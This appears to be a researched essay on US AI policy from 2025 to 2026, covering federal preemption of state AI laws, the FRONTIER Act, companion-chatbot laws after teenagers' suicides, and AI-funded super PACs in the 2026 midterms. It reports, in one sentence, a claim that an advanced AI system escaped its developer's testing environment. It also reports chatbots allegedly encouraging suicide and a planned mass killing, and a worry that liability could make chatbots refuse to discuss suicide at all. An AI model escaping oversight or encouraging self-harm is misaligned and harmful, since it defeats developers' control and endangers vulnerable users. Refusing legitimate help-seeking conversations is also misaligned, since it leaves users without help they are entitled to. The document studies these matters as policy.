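Both sides had money by then. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* cites a *Forbes* estimate of $150 million for the lobbying battle over states' power to regulate AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group with funding from safety-focused and effective altruist donors, was a leading defender of state laws and expected states to act much faster than Congress.

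On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also withheld part of a federal broadband programme's money from states with "onerous" AI laws. He singled out Colorado's discrimination law for criticism in the order.

The order also told Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws. It was to exempt state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions applied only to the proposed law, so they did not protect states from the task force's lawsuits. Hochul signed the RAISE Act less than ten days after Trump's order, which suggests that the threat did not worry her much.

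In recommendations published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" but left much of the detail open. Mitchell (2026), in *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations*, describes the bargaining that followed. Alliance for a Better Future, a new child-safety group with at least $10 million to spend, had already held 15 meetings on Capitol Hill. Nathan Leamer, who runs the pro-industry group Build American AI, said including protections for children was the only way to win those campaigners' support for preemption.

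Leamer was describing an exchange. Once preemption could no longer pass as part of the budget or defence bills, it needed 60 votes in the Senate, and its supporters had to offer something in return for those votes.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had defended the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first bipartisan offer on frontier models by releasing a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Supporters of state laws had already tried to stop it. In May, Tech Oversight (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, urged Trahan to walk away from the negotiations.

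The draft copied much of its substance from the states. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have had to publish reports on new models and tell a federal agency about serious incidents, and the largest would also have had to publish safety frameworks. The draft added checks of large developers every six months by licensed outside auditors, and fines of up to $1 million a day. It also required 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor.

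In return, states could not have enforced any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected this to override a California law on disclosing training data and described the three states' frontier laws as "federalized". States would have kept their power over how people use and sell AI products.

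FPF points out that the line between developing a model and using it is hard to draw. A state law requiring chatbots to respond safely to suicidal users could count as regulating either one, because the company may have to retrain the model to comply. The federal draft was also weaker than some of the state laws it would have replaced. New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours, while the draft usually allowed 15 days.

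ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the draft turned the current floor of state protection into a federal ceiling, and the group ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's state. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed overriding state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* records that the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours. Industry and labour groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best federal proposal on frontier AI so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

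### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors split off the frontier-model rules and introduced them on 23 July as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill sets three tiers of duties, each including the duties of the tier below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has begun training a model above 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
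| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework and follow it; pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The verification organisation would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as the level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Both the benefits and the risk would be forecasts, and a developer that expected its model to cure diseases could justify more danger than one that expected it to write advertisements. The verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry. But almost nobody could sue them if they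 approved a model that later caused a disaster, and the public could not obtain their reports through freedom-of-information requests.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last 45 days, and a final order could last 90 days and be renewed. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the maximum fine for defying an order would be $10 million a day, and no federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way. That limit might have appealed to companies because the administration had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in June. Lau, Frame and colleagues say in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that this standoff affected AI politics around the world.

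In this respect the FRONTIER Act went further than the bill Newsom had vetoed, which gave no official such a power to halt a model. Scott Peters, one of the act's six sponsors, was among the eight California Democrats who had asked Newsom to veto the earlier bill.

Its thresholds could prove too rigid. The official in charge could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with 10²⁵ calculations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it. Newsom had made a similar objection to SB 1047.

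### Narrower preemption and a divided opposition

The July bill would preempt state laws only on the subjects it regulates itself: disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting on catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the preemption clause's targets, and her summary mentions no expiry date. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children and control over state purchasing.

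This satisfied some of the opposition. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, had opposed the June draft. It now supported the bill because the new clause left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states, according to an announcement carried by Capitol Releases. ARI accepted in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) that the sponsors had made progress, but it did not endorse the result.

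A moratorium on all state AI laws had united the defenders of those laws, but a clause about catastrophic risk gave them different interests. Consumer and civil rights groups would keep most of the state laws they cared about. Safety groups would exchange three state laws for a federal one with more powers, but could no longer turn to the states if Congress or the Commerce Department later weakened the federal law. Safety groups differed in how they weighed this trade. A policy manager at Secure AI Now praised the sponsors for listening and wished that such standards had passed a year earlier.

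The wording could be disputed in court. The clause barred "new substantive obligations" on AI developers, which might seem to spare laws already in force, although the sponsors plainly meant to include them. It also defined a developer as anyone who builds or owns an AI model, including many companies too small to have duties under the bill. But it defined catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models, so a court might decide that states could still regulate smaller ones.

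### The Senate talks and the November revision

Events then put pressure on Congress. According to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin said when the bill was introduced that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their own products could threaten human existence. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that members of Congress responded within a week. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill for federal testing of AI systems, and another pair of lawmakers promoted a bill to require a "kill switch".

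John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating their own Senate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. The bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could appeal to a federal court. The bill would also preempt state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should test the models.

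California's SB 53 dropped a duty of care in order to pass, even though California was the most promising state for such a law. A year later, two senior Republicans in Washington were discussing a duty of care.

None of these proposals reached a vote before the November elections. Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not smother American innovation and signalled that the House would not act before its six-week recess. Trump called talk of AI taking over the world a hoax and mocked industry leaders who asked for regulation. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) reports that members of both parties still called for action on 16 September.

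On 19 November, after Democrats won the House, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which any state law more protective than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not yet released the full text. Under a floor, a federal 15-day deadline for incident reports would apply in states that have no deadline, while New York would keep its 72-hour deadline, which a ceiling would replace with the federal one.

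A floor gives companies much less of what they wanted, since they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. The bill may therefore lose the Republican support that made it notable. The present Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will need to reintroduce the bill, and Trump could veto whatever the next Congress passes.

### How far the industry's position moved

Part of the industry and market coalition now accepts federal duties on catastrophic risk. Obernolte went from defending a moratorium with no safeguards to sponsoring legislation for audits and emergency shutdowns. AEI calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Trump's complaint about industry leaders suggests that some of them were asking for regulation.

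Others have moved far less. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, still wants a single national standard. It estimates that preempting state laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the FRONTIER Act. It also continued to fight individual state bills, and in May 2026 it failed to persuade Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law.

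The security incidents and the employees' warnings can explain the urgency of September, but they came too late to explain the June draft, which had been under negotiation since at least May. The state laws better explain the draft's content, which followed them closely. They also changed what companies would face without a federal rule, from no rule in 2024 to three state laws by 2026, with more likely to follow. Supporters of preemption also needed 60 votes in the Senate, so they had to offer safeguards to win Democratic votes. This would probably have been true even if no company had changed its mind about the danger.

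In exchange, they offered rules on catastrophic risk and child safety, but little on discrimination. Rules about weapons and rogue models apply to a handful of companies and do not reopen the parties' older arguments about race and business regulation. Those arguments had made Colorado's insurance bill a party-line fight in 2021.

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, requiring more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The June draft did not include the single-incident condition. Under the July wording, a chatbot that contributed to 60 separate suicides would not qualify, nor would a hiring program that unfairly rejected a million applicants. When the sponsors separated the frontier rules from the larger draft, they left out the notice of AI-related layoffs. The Act also does not cover surveillance, copyright or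 the power demand of data centres.

States could still act on all of these, which is why Public Knowledge could support the bill, but it would do nothing for people in states that did not. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes two Democratic proposals from the same day in October that divide the subject in the same way. One, from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, dealt with catastrophic risk. The other, from a House member, would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers.

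## Chatbots and harm to children

Trump's December 2025 order proposed a federal law that would have left only a few subjects to the states. Child safety was one of them because legislators in both parties already wanted rules for companion chatbots. These programs remember past conversations and simulate a continuing friendship or romance. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, confided in one for months before he killed himself in February 2024. Within two years of his death, California and New York had passed companion chatbot laws, and senators from both parties had proposed banning these chatbots for minors.

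### From the first lawsuit to the first laws

In October 2024, Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character.AI, the company that ran the chatbot. According to court documents described in ABA Journal's *State Regulation*, Sewell had discussed his suicidal thoughts with the chatbot and it had encouraged him. Garcia's lawyers argued that the chatbot was a defective product. American law protects websites from most claims over what their users post, and the Constitution protects most speech, so a claim about defective design had a better chance. In May 2025, the judge let most of the case go ahead and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

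Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the suicidal thinking of their 16-year-old son, Adam, and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Also in August, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and officials responded within weeks.

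| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general | Warned AI companies that they would answer for knowingly harming children |
| 11 September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission | Ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they assess and limit harm to children |
| 16 September 2025 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Heard testimony from Garcia, Matthew Raine and a third parent |
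| 13 October 2025 | Governor Newsom of California | Signed one chatbot bill, SB 243, and vetoed a stricter one, AB 1064 |
| 28 October 2025 | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | Introduced the GUARD Act |
| January 2026 | Google and Character.AI | Agreed to settle Garcia's case on undisclosed terms |

In its inquiry, the Commission demanded information but did not accuse any company of breaking the law. The settlement spared the companies a trial, which might have made public internal documents like those that tobacco companies had to release in lawsuits.

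California and New York both require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to have procedures for preventing harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. California also requires companies to remind users they know to be under 18 every three hours to take a break, and to take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material away from them. People harmed by a violation of California's law can sue. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support for California's bill after legislators weakened it. The group preferred AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversation. Governor Newsom said this restriction was so broad that it might bar minors from chatbots altogether.

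The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbot companies to verify every user's age, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. Its sponsors, a Republican and a Democrat, had held the September hearing.

### State laws and rival bills in Congress

States kept passing laws on AI companions in 2026, with six new laws by the spring and bills in 33 states, according to Pluribus News' *Teen harms fuel wave of laws targeting AI companions*. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reported that New York legislators voted unanimously in June to bar companion chatbots for under-18s, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The bill goes beyond the state's 2025 law.

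The lawsuits also spread beyond harm to children. In March 2026, a father sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to plan a mass killing and later to take his own life, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026). Tulfo and Liu (2026), in *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*, report that in June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, partly over advice a gunman allegedly sought from ChatGPT before a university shooting.

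On 29 June the House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117, only 11 votes above the two-thirds majority its fast-track procedure required. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) describes a package of measures, one of which would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. The House left out preemption of state AI laws, which many Senate Republicans and technology companies wanted, and a "duty of care", which would require online platforms to design their products with children's safety in mind. Both provisions matter more to the rest of this dispute.

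Supporters said states could still adopt stronger rules, but 44 attorneys general warned that the package could limit their power to enforce them. A Senate committee then advanced four bills of its own. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

Other bipartisan pairs of senators also proposed legislation. In June, John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a federal framework for children's chatbots, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In July, News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported that Jon Husted, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic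 interactions with children. By the autumn of 2026, states had passed laws but Congress had only competing bills.

### Allies with different values

Campaigners for these measures included parents' groups, religious conservatives, consumer advocates and state attorneys general. They agreed that companies should be held responsible for chatbots that harm children, but for different reasons.

| Part of the alliance | Examples | General values | Particular demand |
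|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' and children's groups | Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction | Children's welfare comes before profit | Strict limits on companion chatbots |
| Social and religious conservatives | Family Policy Alliance, Institute for Family Studies | Human dignity, the family and parental authority | Age checks and no AI companions for minors |
| Consumer and privacy advocates | Public Citizen, EPIC | Privacy and limits on corporate power | Limits on data use, profiling and advertising |
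| State attorneys general | The 44 who objected to the KIDS Act | The authority of states to protect residents | Freedom to enforce stronger state laws |

*Regulating AI in the States* (Beller, 2025) describes Public Citizen's work on AI companions as part of a wider campaign that also covers insurance decisions and election deepfakes. Brad Littlejohn, a conservative policy writer, starts instead from concern for the family. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, he argues that much of today's AI exploits human weaknesses for profit and deprives young people of real relationships.

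These differences matter when someone has to write the rules. EPIC's *Civil Society Support for Youth AI Privacy Act Senate Commerce Letter* (2026) backs a bill that would stop companies from keeping an open-ended memory of a child's past conversations, profiling minors, or advertising to them through chatbots. The bill would also restrict features that keep children talking, such as unsolicited messages and typing bubbles. A religious conservative can support all of these measures but might still think that no child should have an AI girlfriend, even one that stores little about past conversations.

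There is some evidence that the allies coordinated as well as agreed, though in the advocacy coalition framework's terms the coordination was weak. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* lists parents' groups, the Tech Oversight Project and Encode, which had sponsored California's SB 1047, as supporters of its petition against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Conservatives organised separately, through a group on the messaging app Signal that grew into a formal coalition, and the attorneys general had their own network.

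### What Alliance for a Better Future wanted, and who paid

The Signal group became Alliance for a Better Future (ABF), which launched on 23 March 2026. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) called it a coalition of conservative groups and child-safety advocates. ABF calls itself "pro-innovation", so it is easy to mistake for one of the pro-AI spending groups that appeared at about the same time.

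Alliance for Better Future's demands place it on the other side. Its *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026) accuses technology companies of seeking legal amnesty and trying to eliminate state protections. Janet Kelly, the group's chief executive, told Mitchell that she wanted any national framework from Congress to include the GUARD Act and the Kids Online Safety Act, the main bill containing a duty of care.

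ABF does not oppose preemption in principle, however. Littlejohn, who chairs its policy council, describes its position as "no preemption without protection". ABF endorsed Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposed national AI law and praised its treatment of preemption, according to *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, published by her office. State attorneys general have less reason to accept preemption in exchange for protections, because their own powers are at stake.

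ABF did not name its donors when it launched. Its 2026 tax return is not due until 2027 and may not name them either. Its member organisations include the Heritage Foundation and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, but that does not show they fund it. Its chairman, Tim Estes, founded AngelQ, a company that uses AI to make the internet safer for children, according to The Daily Signal. He might gain if rules kept children away from general-purpose chatbots, though he could equally have founded the company because he was already concerned about children's safety online.

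ABF's launch poll found that likely voters preferred AI safeguards for consumers and children to letting AI operate without restrictions, by 81 per cent to 10. Respondents chose between only those two options, so the result is weak evidence of support for any particular law. The poll also came after California and New York had acted.

### When companies write the child-safety bill

Companies responded partly by supporting weaker bills. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026), a report for NPR, found that technology companies were trying to write state rules that would exempt some of their key products. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* reports that parents in Colorado opposed a chatbot bill that they said Google lobbyists had written. One of the parents was Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter,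 Juliana, had died by suicide after using chatbots. The bill still passed its final reading by 24 votes to 11.

slowtechrevolution, in *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead*, a campaigner's account of testifying beside Montoya, calls the bill worse than doing nothing. Whether that is right depends on what would have followed a defeat. A weak law can make legislators feel that they have dealt with a problem, but it can also be amended, as New York's return to the subject within about a year suggests.

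OpenAI funded its own child-safety group. After Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Common Sense Media's founder filed a ballot initiative to restore the bill's protections, and OpenAI introduced a competing one. The two sides agreed on a joint measure in January 2026. Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition* reports that OpenAI pledged $10 million to the committee of that name and was its only funder as of April. Common Sense Media may have won more through the agreement than it could have alone, but the agreement also gave a company facing lawsuits over children's deaths a say in the protections.

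### Age checks, speech and privacy

A law that treats minors differently needs a way to tell who is a minor. The GUARD Act would require every chatbot user to have an account and prove their age, for example with a government identity document. EFF calls this a surveillance mandate. People ask chatbots about illness, sex and legal trouble, and a company that holds their identity documents alongside those questions could leak both.

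Legislators can avoid requiring companies to check every user's age by applying the rules only when a company knows a user is young, but that gives the company a reason not to find out. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes a Hawaii bill that covers only users whom a company knows, or is reasonably certain, to be minors, and an Arizona bill that covers only minors with accounts. The Arizona bill would not cover a child using a free service without an account. Stronger enforcement therefore tends to require more data collection, and the alliance is divided on this. Kelly welcomed age verification in the White House's March framework, while privacy advocates criticised provisions encouraging it in the House package.

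Campaigners reply that outside services can confirm a user's age without telling the chatbot company who the user is. They can also cite the Supreme Court's June 2025 decision upholding a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites. But that case concerned material that states may lawfully keep from minors, and most chatbot conversation is not of that kind. In 2011 the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children. A ban on companion chatbots would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if courts treated it as a rule about product design.

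In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that age checks and blanket bans have not worked for social media and would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose, writing for a think tank partly funded by technology companies, prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Parental controls do little for children whose parents are absent or are the problem, though these children may also most need somewhere to ask for help.

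Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* warns that some proposals to hold developers liable would also raise new concerns. For example, a company that fears being sued over any conversation about suicide may make its chatbot refuse to discuss the subject, even with a teenager looking for a helpline.

### Identifiable victims, scale and an established field

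Many campaigners assume that this issue moved quickly because legislators could see who had been hurt and already had a venue for dealing with it. In July 2026, ABF acted on the first part of that assumption by announcing a campaign to publish the names, faces and stories of harmed children, beginning with Juliana, apparently Montoya's daughter (Alliance for a Better Future, 2026). Comparing chatbots with other AI harms provides a rough test of the campaigners' assumption.

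| Harm | Identifiable victims | Established policy field | Result by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate images made with AI | Yes | Sexual abuse and harassment | A federal law in May 2025 and an EU ban |
| Companion chatbots and minors | Yes | Children's online safety | At least eight state laws; a disclosure rule passed by the House |
| Companion chatbots and adults | Yes | Product liability, in part | Basic protections in California and New York; lawsuits |
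| Loss of control over advanced AI | No | None | Three state laws on frontier models; no vote in Congress |

If potential scale alone set the agenda, loss of control would have come before companion chatbots, because it could harm far more people. In POLITICO's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, Representative Ted Lieu explained his reluctance to legislate on frontier models: "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm". In Sewell Setzer's case, the harm was already clear. But a legislator who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely may be weighing scale sensibly, so this comparison cannot show whether loss of control ranked lower because it lacked victims or because legislators doubted the danger.

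The timing is better evidence, because legislators acted on a handful of cases before OpenAI first published an estimate of the problem's size. On 27 October 2025, the company said that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million of its 800 million users. By then the parents had testified, the Federal Trade Commission had opened its inquiry and Newsom had signed California's law. Earlier surveys had shown that many teenagers used AI companions, but not how many came to harm.

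The established field of child safety seems to have had its own effect. Adults have also died after long conversations with chatbots, yet California gives minors extra protection, and New York's legislators voted to bar companion chatbots only for minors. Both parties accept restrictions on children that many people would call paternalistic for adults. Campaigners also had lawyers, model bills and sympathetic legislators from their fight against social media companies. The law centre that represented Garcia had already sued those companies on behalf of families. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found Meta liable for harm to young people. Kelly said the verdicts gave her side leverage against an industry with more lobbyists.

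Children's deaths put chatbots on the policy agenda faster than forecasts of catastrophe put frontier AI there, but in both cases California settled for rules that companies could accept. Newsom signed SB 53, on frontier AI, and SB 243, on chatbots, within two weeks of each other. He had vetoed a tougher frontier bill the year before, and he vetoed a tougher chatbot bill the same day he signed SB 243.

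In Congress, the established field of children's online safety became an obstacle to chatbot rules. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91–3 in 2024, but it did not become law, largely because of disputes over its duty of care. Civil liberties groups feared that officials would use the duty to suppress lawful material, such as information for gay and transgender teenagers. Legislators who combined chatbot rules with children's online safety bills gained experienced allies and considerable public sympathy, but even a simple requirement that chatbots disclose they are machines then had to wait until the older dispute was settled.

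## Data centres and the 2026 midterm elections

By the autumn of 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier models or children's chatbots. In the 3 November races for Congress, groups funded by AI executives, investors and employees spent heavily to elect candidates who would regulate AI either lightly or strictly. On the same day, voters in 41 local contests decided on measures about data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI models.

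The election is a rough test of whether funding determines which AI risks politicians hear about. Donors had paid for a fight over rules for AI companies, but no large AI funder had spent comparable sums on complaints about electricity bills and land use. If funding set the agenda, rules for AI companies should have received far more attention than those complaints.

### Four networks and their donors

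Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. Gage describes four networks. In this table, the first belongs to the industry and market coalition, the second to the safety coalition, and the other two to the left populists.

| Network | Main donors | Aim | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their investment firm; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | One light national law that overrides state AI laws | Supports friendly candidates in both parties |
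| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers, backed by both parties | Supports friendly candidates in both parties |
| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers and teachers' unions | Make AI industry money a political liability | Attacks candidates with industry backing |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | Make Democrats the party that stands up to AI companies | Attacks Republicans |

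Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company barred the non-profit from spending the gift on elections. The non-profit still gave more than $24 million to super PACs. Outsiders cannot tell whose money that was, because the non-profit does not have to name its donors. A restricted gift can also free other funds for campaigning.

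Guardrails Alliance was much smaller. It launched in June with $5 million and had raised $11.7 million by October (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). Its supporters also affected the other side's budget. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff.

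### Advertisements that left out AI

Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one praising Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he had "fought back against MAGA", and another calling Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also supported both a Republican and a Democrat in Texas, with messages suited to each party's voters.

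The industry had reason to stay silent, since voters in both parties distrust AI. Public First had a more popular position and could have advertised it, but its consultants may have thought that appeals to party loyalty would win more votes.

Advertisements like these can help elect a grateful legislator, but they do not tell voters or candidates anything about AI. They could affect the agenda only through politicians' gratitude for support or fear of attack. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began donating to candidates open to AI regulation because he worried that others would keep quiet to avoid an attack by a rich opponent. Counting advertisements would not measure that kind of influence.

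One of the election's best-known messages about AI came from Annie Andrews, a Democratic candidate in South Carolina. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) recounts that she ran advertisements against "Data Center Darline", her name for Senator Darline Graham.

### Why the published totals differ

Estimates of AI election money range from about $70 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things. The narrowest counts only independent expenditures reported to the Federal Election Commission, meaning payments for or against a candidate that a group makes without coordinating with any campaign. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts gifts to political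 groups, whether or not the groups had spent them. The largest total, in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), includes money from the cryptocurrency industry.

| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $48 million | Spending by safety groups and individual donors, to mid-October | Curi |
| $72.3 million | Independent expenditures by AI-focused super PACs, to 6 November | Gage |
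| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups | Campaign Legal Center |
| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |

The last figure is consistent with the smaller ones. In a later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) attributes $170 million of it to cryptocurrency, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

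Transfers between groups can also inflate a total. Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by the time of Koltai's analysis, including $40 million to its own Democratic and Republican arms. Adding these transfers to what the arms spent on advertisements would count the same dollars twice. Other money is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's findings, reports that the network sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules. According to Jenkins's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026), some groups also spent money on state races. Totals for federal races exclude that spending.

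Researchers disagree even about a single contest. Leading the Future's support for Graham comes to $3.2 million in FEC records and $4.8 million in press reports.

Gage counted $44.4 million in spending by the safety and populist groups and $27.9 million by the industry's groups. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that Leading the Future had raised more than $140 million, though some of that may have been pledges. The group ended the election with just over $20 million in the bank. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. The election is a poor test of what the industry's money could have done, because the industry held much of it back.

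### Results where AI groups spent heavily

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher in June.

The industry's side could claim that it had punished Bores, who wrote a frontier-model law, and it had won although the other side spent nearly twice as much. But AI safety remained an issue in the race, since Lasher also campaigned on it. Bores said afterwards that the spending had raised AI as an issue, although he had reason to look for some success after losing.

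In the general election, AI groups spent smaller sums on fewer competitive races. Some of the amounts below were for primaries earlier in the year.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $3.2 million to $4.8 million for Graham (Republican) | Lost to Andrews |
| Ohio and Kansas, Senate | Tomorrow Together: $2.5 million against Jon Husted and Roger Marshall (Republicans) | Both lost |
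| Colorado 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican). You Can Push Back, an allied group: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) in the primary | Rutinel won |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Lost to Shomari Figures |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Lost to Don Davis |
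| Montana 1st district | Leading the Future: about $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican). Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Won |

The Ohio and Kansas figure comes from Gold (2026), *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*. The cryptocurrency industry also spent more than $64 million supporting Husted in Ohio, far more than any AI group spent there.

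Party seems to have mattered far more than AI money. Republicans lost every race in the table except Nebraska's, whichever AI network had backed or opposed them. Public First is a useful comparison because it backed candidates from both parties with the same donors and the same aims. Four of its Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two frontier-model bills. Four of its Republicans lost, and only one, Ricketts, won.

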